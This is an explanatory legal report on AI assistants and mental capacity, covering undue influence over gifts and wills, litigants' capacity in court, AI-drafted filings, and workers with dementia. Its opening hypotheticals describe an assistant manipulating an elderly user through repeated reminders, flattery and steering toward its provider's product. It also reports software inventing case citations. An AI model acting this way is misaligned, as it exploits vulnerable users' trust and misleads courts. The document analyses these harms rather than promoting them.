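**Her son controls the assistant.** He set up the tablet, has told the software to mention his debts often, and receives the money. This is ordinary undue influence exerted through software. The automatic presumption that protects children from their parents does not protect parents from their adult children, so Ruth would have to show that she relied on him. A gift of two-thirds of her savings clearly calls for an explanation, which he would have to give. If she did not know he was behind the advice, the deception would help her case, though his lawyer might argue that she trusted the tablet and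 not him.

If she left him the £60,000 in her will instead, her other relatives would have to prove coercion. Months of gentle reminders would probably not count as coercion. A will can also fail if someone dishonestly turns the testator against another person, which lawyers call fraudulent calumny. The son could lose his gift if he had the assistant tell lies about his sister. If the assistant made up the same claims without anyone intending it, there would be no dishonest person to accuse.

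**The company that provides the assistant gains from her decision.** Ruth spends the money on an investment that the company sells through the assistant. Buying something from a business does not normally create the necessary relationship of trust, and Bingham and colleagues say that even a bank has such a relationship with a customer only in exceptional cases. A company whose software reads Ruth's post and pays her bills is more like someone managing her affairs. This purchase might call for an explanation, though an ordinary subscription would not. A court would still have to decide whether the software's recommendations counted as the company's influence. If another firm sold the investment and the company only earned commission, Ruth would also have to show that the seller knew, or had reason to suspect, that something was wrong.

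**The assistant flatters her and the company gains nothing.** Ruth mentions that she likes donkeys. The assistant tells her how generous she is and returns to the subject every evening until she gives the £60,000 to a donkey sanctuary. The sanctuary knows nothing about these conversations, and the company earns nothing from the gift. An innocent recipient may have to return a gift made under someone else's undue influence, so the sanctuary's good faith would not necessarily protect it. Ruth's difficulty is that the influence came from an assistant, which is not a person.

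The outcome would depend on why the law objects to undue influence. The legal scholars Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin argued in 1995 that presumed undue influence is about the claimant's excessive dependence, not the other party's wickedness. Cotton's explanation in *Allcard* fits this view, which gives Ruth a fair argument. The other view is that the law is meant to stop exploitation. Lord Nicholls wrote of a person who abuses trust by preferring their own interests, and software has no interests of its own. An English court would probably follow that language and let the gift stand. California's definition begins with the victim's free will, but its factors also refer to an influencer and what they knew.

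For a will, flattery would almost certainly fall short of coercion, whoever or whatever supplied it.

**Ruth simply depends on the assistant.** She asks it about everything, it answers neutrally, and she decides to make the gift. Her dependence could satisfy the first part of the presumption if the assistant's owner received the money, but dependence alone does not make a gift invalid. That limit is sensible. Without it, disabled people who rely on assistants would have trouble selling a car, because buyers could not be sure that the sale would stand. If Ruth could not weigh the decision even with help, the proper challenge would be to her capacity, not a claim of undue influence.

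### The Law Commission's proposals

The Law Commission thinks undue influence is too difficult to prove in disputes over wills, because it often happens in private and the testator is no longer alive to describe it. In May 2025 it recommended that courts be able to infer undue influence when the evidence gives reasonable grounds to suspect it. A court would consider whether someone had influence over the testator, how that person behaved when the testator made the will, and the surrounding circumstances. If the court inferred undue influence, the person relying on the will would have to prove that there had been none.

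This would help Ruth's other relatives against a son who had written her assistant's instructions, because he would have to explain why he wrote them. It would not help them much against the donkey sanctuary, because the court would still be asking whether a person had coerced her.

The Commission would also put the requirement of knowledge and approval into statute. It suspects that challengers have been alleging a lack of knowledge and approval when their real complaint is undue influence. A clearer line between the two would make it harder to challenge the will of someone who understood every clause but had let an assistant talk them into it.

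The Commission would replace the *Banks* test for capacity with the one in the Mental Capacity Act and add a code of practice on assessing testators. Anyone who prepares wills professionally or for payment would have to take the code into account. A company that charges for AI-drafted wills might well be covered, but the provider of a free general-purpose chatbot probably would not.

These remain proposals. Rose (2026) reported in *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills* on 25 November that the government had come closer than before to committing to reform, particularly on electronic wills.

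Another of the Commission's recommendations would let a court treat any record a testator made, including an electronic document or a recording, as a valid will if it showed their clear and settled intentions, even without witnesses. A judge might then have to decide whether someone who told a chatbot who should inherit their estate meant it, and whether the idea was their own.

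## Courts and people who represent themselves

Someone who conducts their own court case must decide, over months or years, what to claim, which evidence to bring and whether to accept an offer. A lawyer who meets a client regularly may notice that the client can no longer follow the case, as SJ's solicitors did. A person without a lawyer mostly sends documents to a court office and sees a judge for an hour or so every few months. If an AI assistant writes the documents, those hearings become the court's best chance to notice that something is wrong.

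### From a doubt to a litigation friend

In England and Wales, a party who lacks litigation capacity must have a litigation friend, who conducts the case for them. Nobody may take a step in the case until there is one, so a court with serious doubts about a party's capacity may stay (pause) the case while it gathers medical evidence. The other side also has a reason to raise such doubts, because a settlement with a party who lacks capacity can be invalid if no judge has approved it. In *Dunhill v Burgin* (2014), the UK Supreme Court held a settlement invalid for this reason, although nobody had realised that the claimant lacked capacity when she agreed to it.

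In Ontario, a judge can order a party to undergo a capacity assessment. If the other side asks for one, it must show that the party's capacity matters to the case and that there is "good reason to believe" the allegation of incapacity has substance. The judge also considers the person's wishes and the harm that might follow without an assessment, because a compulsory psychiatric examination is a serious intrusion. A party who lacks capacity needs a litigation guardian and a lawyer.

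Doubts about the litigant's capacity first came from the other side's psychiatrist in one recent case, the litigant's own lawyers in another and the other side's lawyers in a third, rather than from a judge. Two of the cases were English and one was Canadian.

### The evidence about TLA

TLA, a man the court did not name, sued an NHS trust in 2021 for breaching his confidentiality. The trust admitted sending two clinical letters to his GP against his instructions, but disputed the rest of his claim. He claimed losses of over £350,000, partly for psychiatric injury, so the trust asked a psychiatrist, Dr Susan Bradbury, to report on him. The trust had not asked her about his capacity, but after two video interviews she concluded that he could not weigh information about the case because of what she diagnosed as paranoid personality disorder. The trust's solicitors told the court, which stayed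 the claim in July 2025.

A year later, Judge Wall held in the High Court that nobody had shown that TLA lacked capacity. Dr Bradbury had never assessed litigation capacity before. She had started from her diagnosis of TLA, although *JB* requires assessors to consider first whether the person can make the decision, and she admitted that she found it hard to separate his decision-making from the diagnosis. The judge also thought she had confused an unwise claim with an inability to decide. The judge preferred the evidence of Dr Olga Chelidoni, a psychologist who had started with the decisions in the case and described how TLA reasoned through them.

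The judge also relied on how TLA had run this case and others. Nothing in the judgment mentions AI or suggests that TLA used it, but courts will look for the same kinds of evidence about litigants who use AI. The table covers a hypothetical litigant with a similar record whose AI assistant had drafted all the papers without the court's knowledge.

| Evidence the judge considered | What it would be worth after undisclosed AI drafting |
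|---|---|
| Eight hearings at which no judge raised a concern | A good deal if the litigant spoke unaided, less if they read from a script |
| Answers from the witness box about lawyers, mediation and the risks of a trial | Nearly as much as before |
| Written submissions that earlier judges had rejected without suggesting they were incoherent | Almost nothing |
| Finding and instructing an expert on capacity | Little, because an assistant can suggest an expert and write the instructions |
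| Keeping to time limits and choosing what to ask during the hearing | Most of its value, though an assistant could have prepared the list of questions |
| No breach of any case management order | Little, because an assistant can keep track of deadlines |
| Success in an employment tribunal, where he had a lawyer | His oral evidence there would still count, but not the quality of the papers |

TLA's oral testimony gave the judge the best evidence. He explained that he had turned down mediation because he wanted full disclosure first and because the trust had offered to pay for legal advice without saying how much it would pay. An AI assistant could have supplied both reasons the night before. But when the trust's barrister pressed him on his conditions, he recognised that the trust would not want a "moving target" and that his answer was now on the record. Follow-up questions like these serve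 the same purpose as the changed facts in Ruth's last interview.

The eight hearings are weaker evidence than they look, because judges at case management hearings are mostly thinking about timetables and start by presuming capacity. Judge Wall found that TLA sometimes lacked focus but came back to the point when redirected. Another judge might attribute that manner to confusion after reading muddled papers, but to nerves after reading fluent ones. So undisclosed drafting can also affect how a court interprets what it sees in person.

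Dr Bradbury credited TLA's tribunal success to his lawyer. The judge still gave the success some weight, since neither the lawyer nor the tribunal had raised concerns about TLA's capacity. Dr Bradbury's objection would be stronger if an AI assistant had done the lawyer's work, because no professional would have spent hours talking to TLA. The judge also pointed out that a represented litigant still has to give instructions and decide whether to accept advice. The same standard suits a litigant who uses an AI assistant. Good papers do not help them conduct the case if they cannot reject the assistant's suggestions.

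### Does acting alone take more ability?

In January 2024 a judge sentenced Lioubov Macpherson to prison for posting videos of her daughter online in breach of court orders. She appealed, but that November her lawyers came to doubt her capacity to conduct the appeal. She believed that professionals were conspiring to torture her daughter, who has schizophrenia, and she kept raising decisions about her daughter's care that were not under appeal. She refused to see a psychiatrist, so he based his report on documents. He found her highly intelligent and articulate in writing, but thought that a delusional disorder probably stopped her from weighing information.

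In the Court of Protection's *Lioubov Macpherson v Sunderland City Council* (2025), Mrs Justice Theis decided that Macpherson had capacity for the appeal, and that she had also had capacity in January 2024. Theis gave more weight to Macpherson's record in court than to the psychiatrist's report, which was hesitant and thinly reasoned. Macpherson had held much the same views for years while taking part in many hearings. In May 2023 she had argued an earlier appeal herself, drafting the grounds and making oral submissions that the appeal judges called "comprehensive". Theis counted hearings both with and without lawyers in Macpherson's favour, and did not hold that representing oneself takes more ability.

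The council's barrister also complained that the psychiatrist, when asked for documents supporting his view, had picked out legal arguments written by Macpherson's lawyers. No AI was involved, but an assessor could easily make the same mistake with AI-drafted papers, which usually carry only the litigant's name.

In *Beaulnes et. al. v. Pratt* (2026), Associate Justice Kamal of the Ontario Superior Court of Justice held that people need more ability to represent themselves than to manage property or "provide legal advice". The last phrase looks like a slip, and Canadian Lawyer's article of the same title takes it to mean instructing a lawyer. People who represent themselves have to understand the case and also take the procedural steps, such as attending conferences and answering questions.

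Jean-François Beaulnes and his parents were suing a dermatologist. Speaking causes Jean-François severe facial pain, and his doctor said he did well in writing and at his own pace. He had attended no hearings, and his father spoke for him, although his father was not a lawyer and no court had appointed him. The family had told the court that Jean-François was incapable of "managing the proceeding". They asked for him to take part only in writing and never live.

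The judge refused for the time being and ordered a capacity assessment by video. There was evidence that the family had used language models to draft and edit documents, and the judge thought AI might also shape Beaulnes's written answers to the dermatologist's questions. The judge was also unsure whether Beaulnes was directing the case or had written his own affidavit free from influence. This case comes closer than the English ones to AI masking a litigant's incapacity, but not very close. The judge did not find that Beaulnes lacked capacity, and the doubts about who was directing the case mostly concerned his father.

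The judge warned against confusing disability with incapacity, but counted Beaulnes's inability to attend live hearings as a reason to doubt that he could manage the case. Someone who cannot talk without pain may still fully understand his claim. The point about fairness is stronger, because the dermatologist is entitled to test Beaulnes's account. Typed answers in front of a neutral observer, with AI switched off, might protect both of them, though Beaulnes's doctor advised against any live communication. The judge left room for a compromise after the assessment and told the assessor to work in writing as far as possible, which means the assessor will also have to find out whether Beaulnes is writing the answers himself.

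An assistant might reduce the capacity a person needs to litigate alone by taking over some of the procedural work, and it might also help them understand the case. The leading English test, from *Masterman-Lister v Brutton* (2002), is whether the litigant can understand the issues with "such proper explanation from legal advisers" and other experts as the case requires. A litigant who can follow the case only after a chatbot has explained it could argue that this help should count too, since the Mental Capacity Act requires all practicable help. That seems right if the explanation is accurate and the litigant then makes the decision. But someone has to check the explanation, and a litigant who needs it is badly placed to do so. None of these three judgments settles the point.

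### How far AI has entered court filings

For about two decades, roughly 11% of civil cases in US federal courts, excluding prisoners' cases, involved people without lawyers. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the share had reached 16.8% by fiscal 2025. The growth was concentrated in simpler categories, such as consumer credit and civil rights, and absent from complex ones, such as patents. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 27,370 suits by self-represented people in 2023 and 41,490 in 2025.

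AI is a likely cause of the rise in self-representation, but other things changed over the same years. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, used prisoners' petitions in the same districts as a comparison. Self-representation in other cases rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to those petitions, or 5.7 after they adjusted for an earlier upward trend. Prisoners presumably have much less access to chatbots, so the gap is consistent with an effect of AI but doesn't prove one.

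Shah and Levy also checked complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) for AI-generated text. They ran 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, and flagged a complaint if Pangram gave any probability above zero that AI had generated its contents. Only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 was flagged, so false alarms seem rare. The flagged share then rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026.

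The 18% covers complaints filed by lawyers as well as by people representing themselves. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises Shah and Levy for trusting a detector and neglecting other causes such as the economy, but it wrongly describes the sample as self-represented filings only. Shah and Levy think their sample contains too few self-represented filings. If self-represented people use AI more than lawyers do, the true share of complaints with AI text would be higher than 18%.

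Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026) examines only self-represented complaints, in civil rights cases and a mix of other statutory cases. It scores each complaint on three features common in AI text: even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and certain words that AI overuses. Among complaints not written on a standard form, the share with high scores rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. Because the score measures style, it will miss well-edited AI text and flag some complaints by people who write that way without AI.

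### Clearer papers and a plaintiff who did not understand hers

Several judges say these filings have improved. In MIT Technology Review's *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026), Judge Braswell says she is seeing "better-drafted pleadings". Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports that Vera Scanlon, a magistrate judge in New York, told a conference she had seen better pleadings and more informed responses to motions to dismiss. She had also read a brief that seemed to make sense until she found that it cited nonexistent cases.

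Litigants' results have not improved with their writing. In Cohen-Sasson's study, the flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.4 in the others, but courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases that had ended and 53.6% of the other ended cases. Shah and Levy found that outright wins for self-represented litigants remained below 1% of the cases that ended within 180 days. TLA's rejected application shows that a weak claim is not a sign of incapacity.

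A foreclosure case in Arizona shows how little the person who files such papers may understand. A widow who had taken over her household's finances after her husband died was about to lose her home. From April 2024 to September 2025, she paid $1,000 a month to a company called Clearpoint, which prepared her court papers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Business Is Apparently Selling AI-Hallucination-Filled Documents to Unwary Litigants, Court Says* reproduces much of Judge Michael Liburdi's order. The widow "did not understand any of the legal documents" she submitted, followed the company's instructions, and did not know that it had apparently used AI. These are still allegations, which the judge referred to the state bar and the attorney general to investigate.

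The lender's lawyers found more than sixty passages in her papers with inapplicable law, invented cases or distorted quotations. The judge ordered her to explain them, so she asked a friend who was an attorney, who went through the papers with her. At the next hearing she conceded that she had not met the requirements for the order she had requested. She wanted her loan reinstated and did not want to keep suing.

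In this documented case, AI-drafted papers hid a litigant's lack of understanding but not incapacity, since she made a sensible decision once somebody explained the case to her. Worryingly, the problem was discovered through the software's invented citations. If it had cited real cases accurately, the lender's lawyers would have had less to complain about and the judge might not have asked her anything. Invented citations are a nuisance for courts, but for now they also prompt judges to question the people who file them. As software improves, judges will lose that prompt, and the improvement won't help litigants understand their cases.

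### Help with answers in the courtroom

In *Jones v. Delta Air Lines* (2026), a woman representing herself sued the airline for employment discrimination. During her deposition (questioning under oath before trial), she acknowledged that ChatGPT was helping her answer. Judge DeClercq held an emergency conference and told her not to use "ChatGPT or any other AI platform" to help her answer (eDiscovery Today, *Case Where Plaintiff Tried to Use*, 2026). The court had already extended its deadlines twice and made several accommodations for her (Berman, *Deponent's Use of A.I. to Answer Deposition Questions Barred*, 2026). It later dismissed her case because she had repeatedly failed to hand over evidence, not because she had used ChatGPT. Nothing in either account suggests that she lacked capacity.

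The ban makes sense for a witness because the airline's lawyers wanted to know what she remembered, and software that was not present at the events can only rephrase her memory or add to it. The Ontario judge took the same view of pre-trial questioning in Beaulnes's case.

Lawyers often read their arguments from notes that somebody else wrote. In *Dewald v. MassMutual*, a New York appeal court let a man representing himself submit a recorded argument. The New York State Bar Association's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era* describes the judges' surprise when they learned that the speaker was an AI avatar. If he had read the same script aloud in court, the judges could at least have stopped him and asked what a sentence meant.

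A ban on "any other AI platform" could also silence a disabled witness whose communication aid uses a language model to finish words. A judge could allow the aid with its suggestions switched off or, if the witness needs them, use a message-passing test like the one proposed for Martin.

### What a disclosure form tells the court

Most court rules on AI are meant to keep out invented cases. Some courts ban its use altogether, as Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* reports, and others ask people to certify that their filings are accurate. According to Sookman's *Here is a speech I prepared for the JusticeNet Advisory Board Meeting* (2026), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal forbids citing nonexistent cases and submitting fabricated evidence, including material made by AI. Shah and Levy say that most US federal district courts now require lawyers to certify whether they used AI.

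A court can apply a rule about accuracy to a document without knowing anything about the person who filed it. If a rule requires people to disclose AI use, the court learns that it should discount polished writing, but little else. Suppose a court adds a box to its claim form that says "I used AI to prepare this document". A man who needed help with English would tick it, and so would a dyslexic woman who wanted her spelling checked. Someone with dementia who has no idea what the claim is about would also tick it, if the assistant filled in the form. The Arizona plaintiff would truthfully have left it blank.

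Asking for more detail about a person's AI use helps only if the detail is relevant. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, a 2026 case in Colorado, the company asked the court to make a self-represented man name the AI tool he was using (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). The name matters for protecting the company's confidential documents, but the court would learn almost nothing from it about the man's understanding.

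A self-represented litigant's prompts to an AI assistant might reveal a lot about his capacity. If he has typed "what is this case about?" every morning for a month, a judge would want to know. But prompts also contain private worries and half-formed arguments, and routinely demanding them would discourage people from asking an assistant for help they need. Mondaq's *Subpoena for AI Prompts of Pro Se Civil Litigant Denied* reports that one court refused to make a self-represented defendant hand over his prompts. Whether such conversations are privileged is a separate question.

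### Ten minutes with a judge

Many people would have no help without an AI assistant. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) describes a father who used ChatGPT, along with advice from friends and court clerks, in an international custody case and won at the Supreme Court. The plaintiff in *Morgan* complained that giving up AI tools while the company's lawyers kept theirs would create an "unfair technological gap." The federal court in northern New York offers its own chatbot, Pro Se Pal, which helps people with procedure and paperwork but is not allowed to give legal advice.

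It is harder to say how much courts lose when they no longer see muddled papers. In TLA's and Macpherson's cases, doubts about capacity arose from strong beliefs, and in Beaulnes's mostly from his absence and his father's role. None began with incoherent writing. But published judgments are a poor guide to how often such writing raises doubts, because they don't record the cases where a clerk gets a confused letter and quietly finds the writer some help.

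Wrongly doubting a litigant's capacity also does harm. TLA's claim was on hold for a year, and his separate county court claim was also stayed, before a judge confirmed that he could continue. Treating AI use as a reason to doubt capacity would cause more such delays.

A better safeguard would be for the judge to talk briefly with every self-represented litigant near the start of a case, whether or not they use AI. The judge could ask them to explain, without notes or a device, what they want, what the other side says, what would happen if they lost and what might make them settle. These questions cover the decisions that Judge Wall explored with TLA. Self-represented people filed 41,490 federal suits in 2025. Ten minutes for each would take about 6,900 hours, an average of roughly 74 hours a year in each of the 94 federal districts. Judges would notice the extra work, particularly as filings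 are still rising, but some of these litigants already have an early hearing.

Nervous people, and people with speech or memory difficulties, will sometimes answer poorly in ten minutes. After a poor answer, the court should therefore first offer an interpreter, a communication aid or a plain explanation, and then let the person try again. That would have been enough for the Arizona plaintiff. A capacity assessment would follow only if the person still could not say what they wanted from the case.

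## Employers, job applicants and workers with cognitive decline

Employers usually care more about competence than mental capacity, so masking at work mostly means hiding a loss of skill. There seem to be no figures on how often AI assistants do this for workers with cognitive decline, but economists have measured what employers lose when AI writes job applications.

### What a customised application used to show

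On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on the site from 2021 to mid-2024. They had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it engaged with the particular job. Near-copies of a worker's other proposals got no credit for customisation.

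Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employers favoured customised proposals. Scoring one standard deviation higher on customisation (roughly 3 points) helped a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs with bids of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to care, because workers who spent longer on an application wrote more customised proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average application took under a minute and a half, so employers could learn something from even a little effort.

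By 2024 the same improvement was worth about $15, and among hired workers the score no longer predicted whether a job would earn a five-star rating. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. AI-written proposals that took workers longer tended to score lower.

To work out how this might change who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert built a model on the economist Michael Spence's idea that a signal is informative if able people find it easier to send than others do. In the model, each worker knows their own ability and what it would cost them to do the job. They choose a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. More effort tends to make the proposal more customised, though luck also affects the result. Abler workers find this effort easier and put in more of it, so employers can use the proposal as a rough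 guide to ability.

The researchers fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated hiring without proposals, with employers choosing on price and profile. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Profiles were a poor substitute for proposals because ratings, country and similar details explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. More able workers also tended to have higher costs, which made it harder for them to compete on price.

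These figures come from a simulation of an extreme case in which proposals carry no information. Employers still gave proposals some weight in 2024, so the actual change in who got hired was probably smaller.

### Employers turn to work histories

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com's introduction of an AI letter-writing tool in April 2023. Employers could not see who had used it. Only workers on certain paid plans had access, so the researchers could make a difference-in-differences comparison. They measured how much letters changed among workers with access and subtracted the change among workers without it, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier and might have affected the groups differently, so they had to assume that its effect had settled by the time the tool launched.

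Access to the tool made letters more tailored to the job by 0.16 standard deviations on average, a figure that includes the many letters workers with access wrote without it. For letters written with the tool, the estimated effect was 1.31 standard deviations. People who had previously sent generic letters gained the most. Workers with access also seemed to get slightly more callbacks (private messages from an employer), but that result was fragile.

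The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the tool launched. This figure compares the whole market before and after the launch, so other events in those months may have contributed. The drop came in the first month, which suggests that the tool was a cause. It was also larger among employers who had hired on the site before.

Even in letters written without the site's tool, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 36%. Some of those workers may have used ChatGPT instead, but others presumably wrote their own letters, which employers still trusted less. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score on the site rose by 22%, as employers gave more weight to work histories.

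Cui and colleagues found no clear change in the share of jobs that employers filled or workers completed. One might expect more jobs to fail if employers had begun hiring much less able people. But the data cover only the five months after the launch and come from a site where past reviews are unusually easy to check.

Neither study measured cognitive decline or mental incapacity. A freelancer in the bottom fifth may be a mediocre programmer, so the percentages do not apply to workers with dementia. Once nearly anyone can send a good letter, however, employers start to give all letters less weight. This mechanism still applies to workers with dementia, and it is the same for clear letters to a court.

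Work histories are hard to fake, but they are a poor replacement if the worry is recent decline, because they describe the past. An engineer whose memory began to fail last year may have thirty good years on record, while a disabled applicant who has spent long periods out of work has little on record. An employer who relies on histories could easily miss the engineer's decline and reject the disabled applicant.

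People also differ in how well they use AI. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that the more applicants differ in their ability to add polish with little effort, the harder it is for any screening rule to identify real quality. An applicant with mild cognitive impairment could seem more capable than they are if they have a well-chosen assistant, or less capable if they find the software difficult.

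### Eleven people still at work

For *Digital tools to support people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia*, Dixon, Gilman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 workers with early dementia, mild cognitive impairment or subjective cognitive decline (a decline they had noticed themselves). The participants included a lawyer, a chef, a manufacturing engineer and a freelance writer. The researchers also went through the participants' work step by step to find where they wanted help.

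These workers were keen to try new AI tools and could explore them on their own. Without accommodations from their employers, they were using digital tools, including AI, to manage their difficulties themselves. This shows that workers with cognitive decline can arrange their own help, which an employer may know nothing about. The one-page report does not name the tools or record what anyone had told an employer, so it is not evidence that these workers were hiding a diagnosis.

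The tools did not adjust when people's abilities changed from one moment to the next. Some workers also gave up tools that might have helped because they worried that using them would reveal how much their abilities had changed. An assistant can therefore expose a difficulty as well as hide it, and people who fear exposure may work with less help than they need.

A participant with a spinal cord injury in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) said, "I don't really tell people my disability; I tell AI my disability." This participant was open about the injury when asked and had no cognitive decline, but the remark shows how an assistant can have more information about a person's disability than an employer does, without anyone intending to deceive.

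*Long COVID Prevalence, Disability, and Accommodations* (2026) suggests that working from home during the pandemic may have met some disabled employees' needs before they had to ask, a possible case of "unintentional accommodation". An office that gives everyone an AI assistant may be doing the same for an employee whose memory is failing.

James Fletcher and Olivia Brown of the University of Bath want employers to do this deliberately. In *People with dementia could stay in the workplace longer*, they describe Paul, a finance administrator who put £7,000,000 of costs in a report instead of £700,000. Afraid of being accused of fraud, he told his boss about his recent dementia diagnosis. His six weeks of sick leave became six months and then early retirement, which he still regrets.

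Fletcher and Brown argue that language models can find a missing word or turn a document into short, plain sentences, and that software can enter figures into spreadsheets. Older workers would then be free to use their experience and contacts. This is a reasonable case for trying such tools, but Paul's story shows only that he lost his job without them. If an AI assistant had caught his extra zero, he might have kept working and his boss might never have learned of the diagnosis.

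### Helping with a job or taking it over

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), a worker is qualified if they can perform the essential functions of the job, with or without reasonable accommodation. The employer must accommodate limitations it knows about unless doing so would cause undue hardship. It does not have to remove an essential function from the job.

An American case about a human helper, decided long before AI assistants, shows how hard it can be to tell whether help lets a worker perform a duty or removes that duty from the job. Kathleen Borkowski, a school library teacher, had problems with memory and concentration after a serious head injury. The school district knew about the injury when it hired her. After an unannounced visit, one of her principals reported that pupils had talked, yelled and whistled without her correcting them, and the district later refused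 her tenure. Borkowski accepted that her performance had been inadequate, but said she could do the job with an aide to help her keep order.

*Borkowski v. Valley Central School District* (1995) concerned a teacher who wanted an aide to help keep order in class. The Second Circuit applied an older disability law that now uses the same standards as the ADA. The judges reasoned that a reader for a blind clerk leaves the clerk to take in, process and act on the information, which is what the job requires. But if heavy lifting is essential to a job, having a colleague do all of it removes that part of the job. The aide at first seemed more like the colleague, but the judges would not rely on intuition. Keeping order might not be essential to Borkowski's job if, for example, other teachers already had aides for it. The judges sent the case back for more evidence without deciding whether she should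 have an aide.

The court also held that an accommodation is reasonable only if its costs are not clearly disproportionate to its benefits. Many AI assistants cost far less than an aide's salary, so disputes over them are more likely to be about what they do, or whether they keep the employer's confidential data safe, than about cost.

American law is less settled on tools that make work easier for someone who could manage without them. HR Dive reports that in *Tudor v. Whitehall*, the same appeal court held in March 2025 that such workers may still be entitled to an accommodation. The case concerned a teacher with post-traumatic stress disorder who wanted a short break every afternoon. Federal guidance on remote work from February 2026 is narrower. It says the ADA does not require accommodations that "only mitigate symptoms" without enabling essential functions, according to HR Law Watch's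 *Key employer takeaways from recent federal guidance on remote work policies* (2026). Gibson Dunn's *Federal Agencies Offer Guidance on When Employers Must Allow Disabled Employees* (2026) notes that the guidance is non-binding and addressed to federal agencies.

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires employers to make reasonable adjustments when a working practice, or the lack of an aid, puts a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage. The main question is whether the adjustment is reasonable, including whether it would work, because the Act has no separate test of essential functions. The University of Bath's *Dementia should not automatically end working lives* suggests shared calendars, automated reminders, voice interfaces and AI-assisted tools. An employer has no duty to adjust if it does not know about the disability and could not reasonably be expected to know. A worker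 whose AI assistant hides every difficulty may therefore lose the right to other adjustments.

### When an employer may ask about health

The EEOC's *Questions and Answers*, from the American agency that enforces the ADA at work, divides employment into three stages:

- Before a job offer, an employer may not ask about disability or require a medical examination, even if it is relevant to the job.
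- After a conditional offer, it may do both, as long as it treats everyone entering the same kind of job alike.
- Once the person is working, it generally needs a reasonable belief, based on objective evidence, that a medical condition will stop them performing essential functions or make them a direct threat.

British employers are also usually not allowed to ask about health before offering a job, but they can ask health questions if they need the answers to establish whether the applicant can do something intrinsic to the work.

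The third American rule protects workers from prying, but it depends on evidence that an AI assistant can remove. If a worker's reports are accurate and on time, a manager has no objective reason to ask about the worker's memory. That is a good result for most desk jobs, but it is more worrying in jobs where the danger is a rare event that has not happened yet.

The EEOC allows periodic medical examinations in a few jobs that affect public safety, such as police officer and airline pilot, if the examinations address specific concerns about the work. An employer can always ask whether someone can perform their job functions, and it can discipline an employee for poor work without knowing the cause.

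### A clerk and a controller with the same assistant

Anita and Colin are hypothetical workers with mild cognitive impairment. Anita is an accounts clerk at a builders' merchant, and Colin watches the alarms in the control room of a chemical plant. They use the same AI assistant, which keeps notes, compares new information with old records and recommends what to do next.

| Task | What the assistant does | Does it help or take over? |
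|---|---|---|
| Anita enters invoices | Reads them and fills in the amounts | Takes over, but if every clerk uses software for this, it is probably not an essential function |
| Anita deals with a suspicious bill | Finds the original order and points out the difference | Helps, if she decides what to do about it |
| Colin writes the handover notes | Drafts them from the shift's records | Helps, if he can check them |
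| Colin decides whether to shut down a reactor | Recommends an action | Takes over, if he cannot judge the recommendation |

Suppose a supplier emails Anita new bank details. The assistant flags that they don't match the old ones, and she rings the supplier on a number she already has. She is doing the essential part of the job with help, like the blind clerk with a reader. If she instead approves whatever the assistant recommends, the assistant has taken over that part. Her employer may still accept this, because a manager signs off large payments, there is usually time to catch a mistake, and the invoices can wait if the system goes down for an afternoon.

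Colin may have two minutes to work out why the pressure is rising. Checklists and alarm summaries help any controller, and using them is not evidence for or against his fitness. But the plant employs a human controller partly for the occasions when the software is wrong, or when the fault that caused the emergency has also disabled it. If Colin can no longer recognise those occasions, the assistant has removed an essential function from his job, even if he follows its advice perfectly on every ordinary shift.

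His ordinary record would be a poor guide to his fitness. Suppose, for illustration, that the plant has 200 serious alarms a year and the assistant's advice is right for 196 of them. Any controller follows the good advice. A fit controller notices nine out of ten of the errors, while one who has lost the ability to check notices one in ten. The fit controller then makes 0.4 wrong decisions a year, and the impaired one makes 3.6.

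The impaired controller makes nine times as many wrong decisions as the unimpaired one, but their success rates are 98.2% and 99.8%. A manager reviewing the impaired controller's work each month would have no wrong decisions to find in nearly three months out of four.

### Should workers have to disclose a diagnosis?

A duty to tell the employer about cognitive decline would benefit the public and, in some ways, the worker. Borkowski's school district could not dismiss her for problems caused by a known disability without considering an accommodation. A worker who says nothing may be disciplined for the same problems. According to Lee (2024), a constructive response from the employer helps people with young-onset dementia stay in work, and so does the diagnosis itself, as "a ticket for support".

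Paul's disclosure did not get him that kind of support. Dixon and colleagues note that people often lose their jobs because of difficulties at work, either before or soon after a diagnosis, and Lee recommends training employers to reduce stigma. In the University of Bath's *Digital technology and AI can support workers with dementia*, Fletcher says of employers' plans for dementia that "there are very rarely strategies in place". These sources make it understandable that workers would choose not to disclose their decline, but they do not show how often disclosure itself leads to job loss, because some workers who lost their jobs would have lost them over their mistakes anyway.

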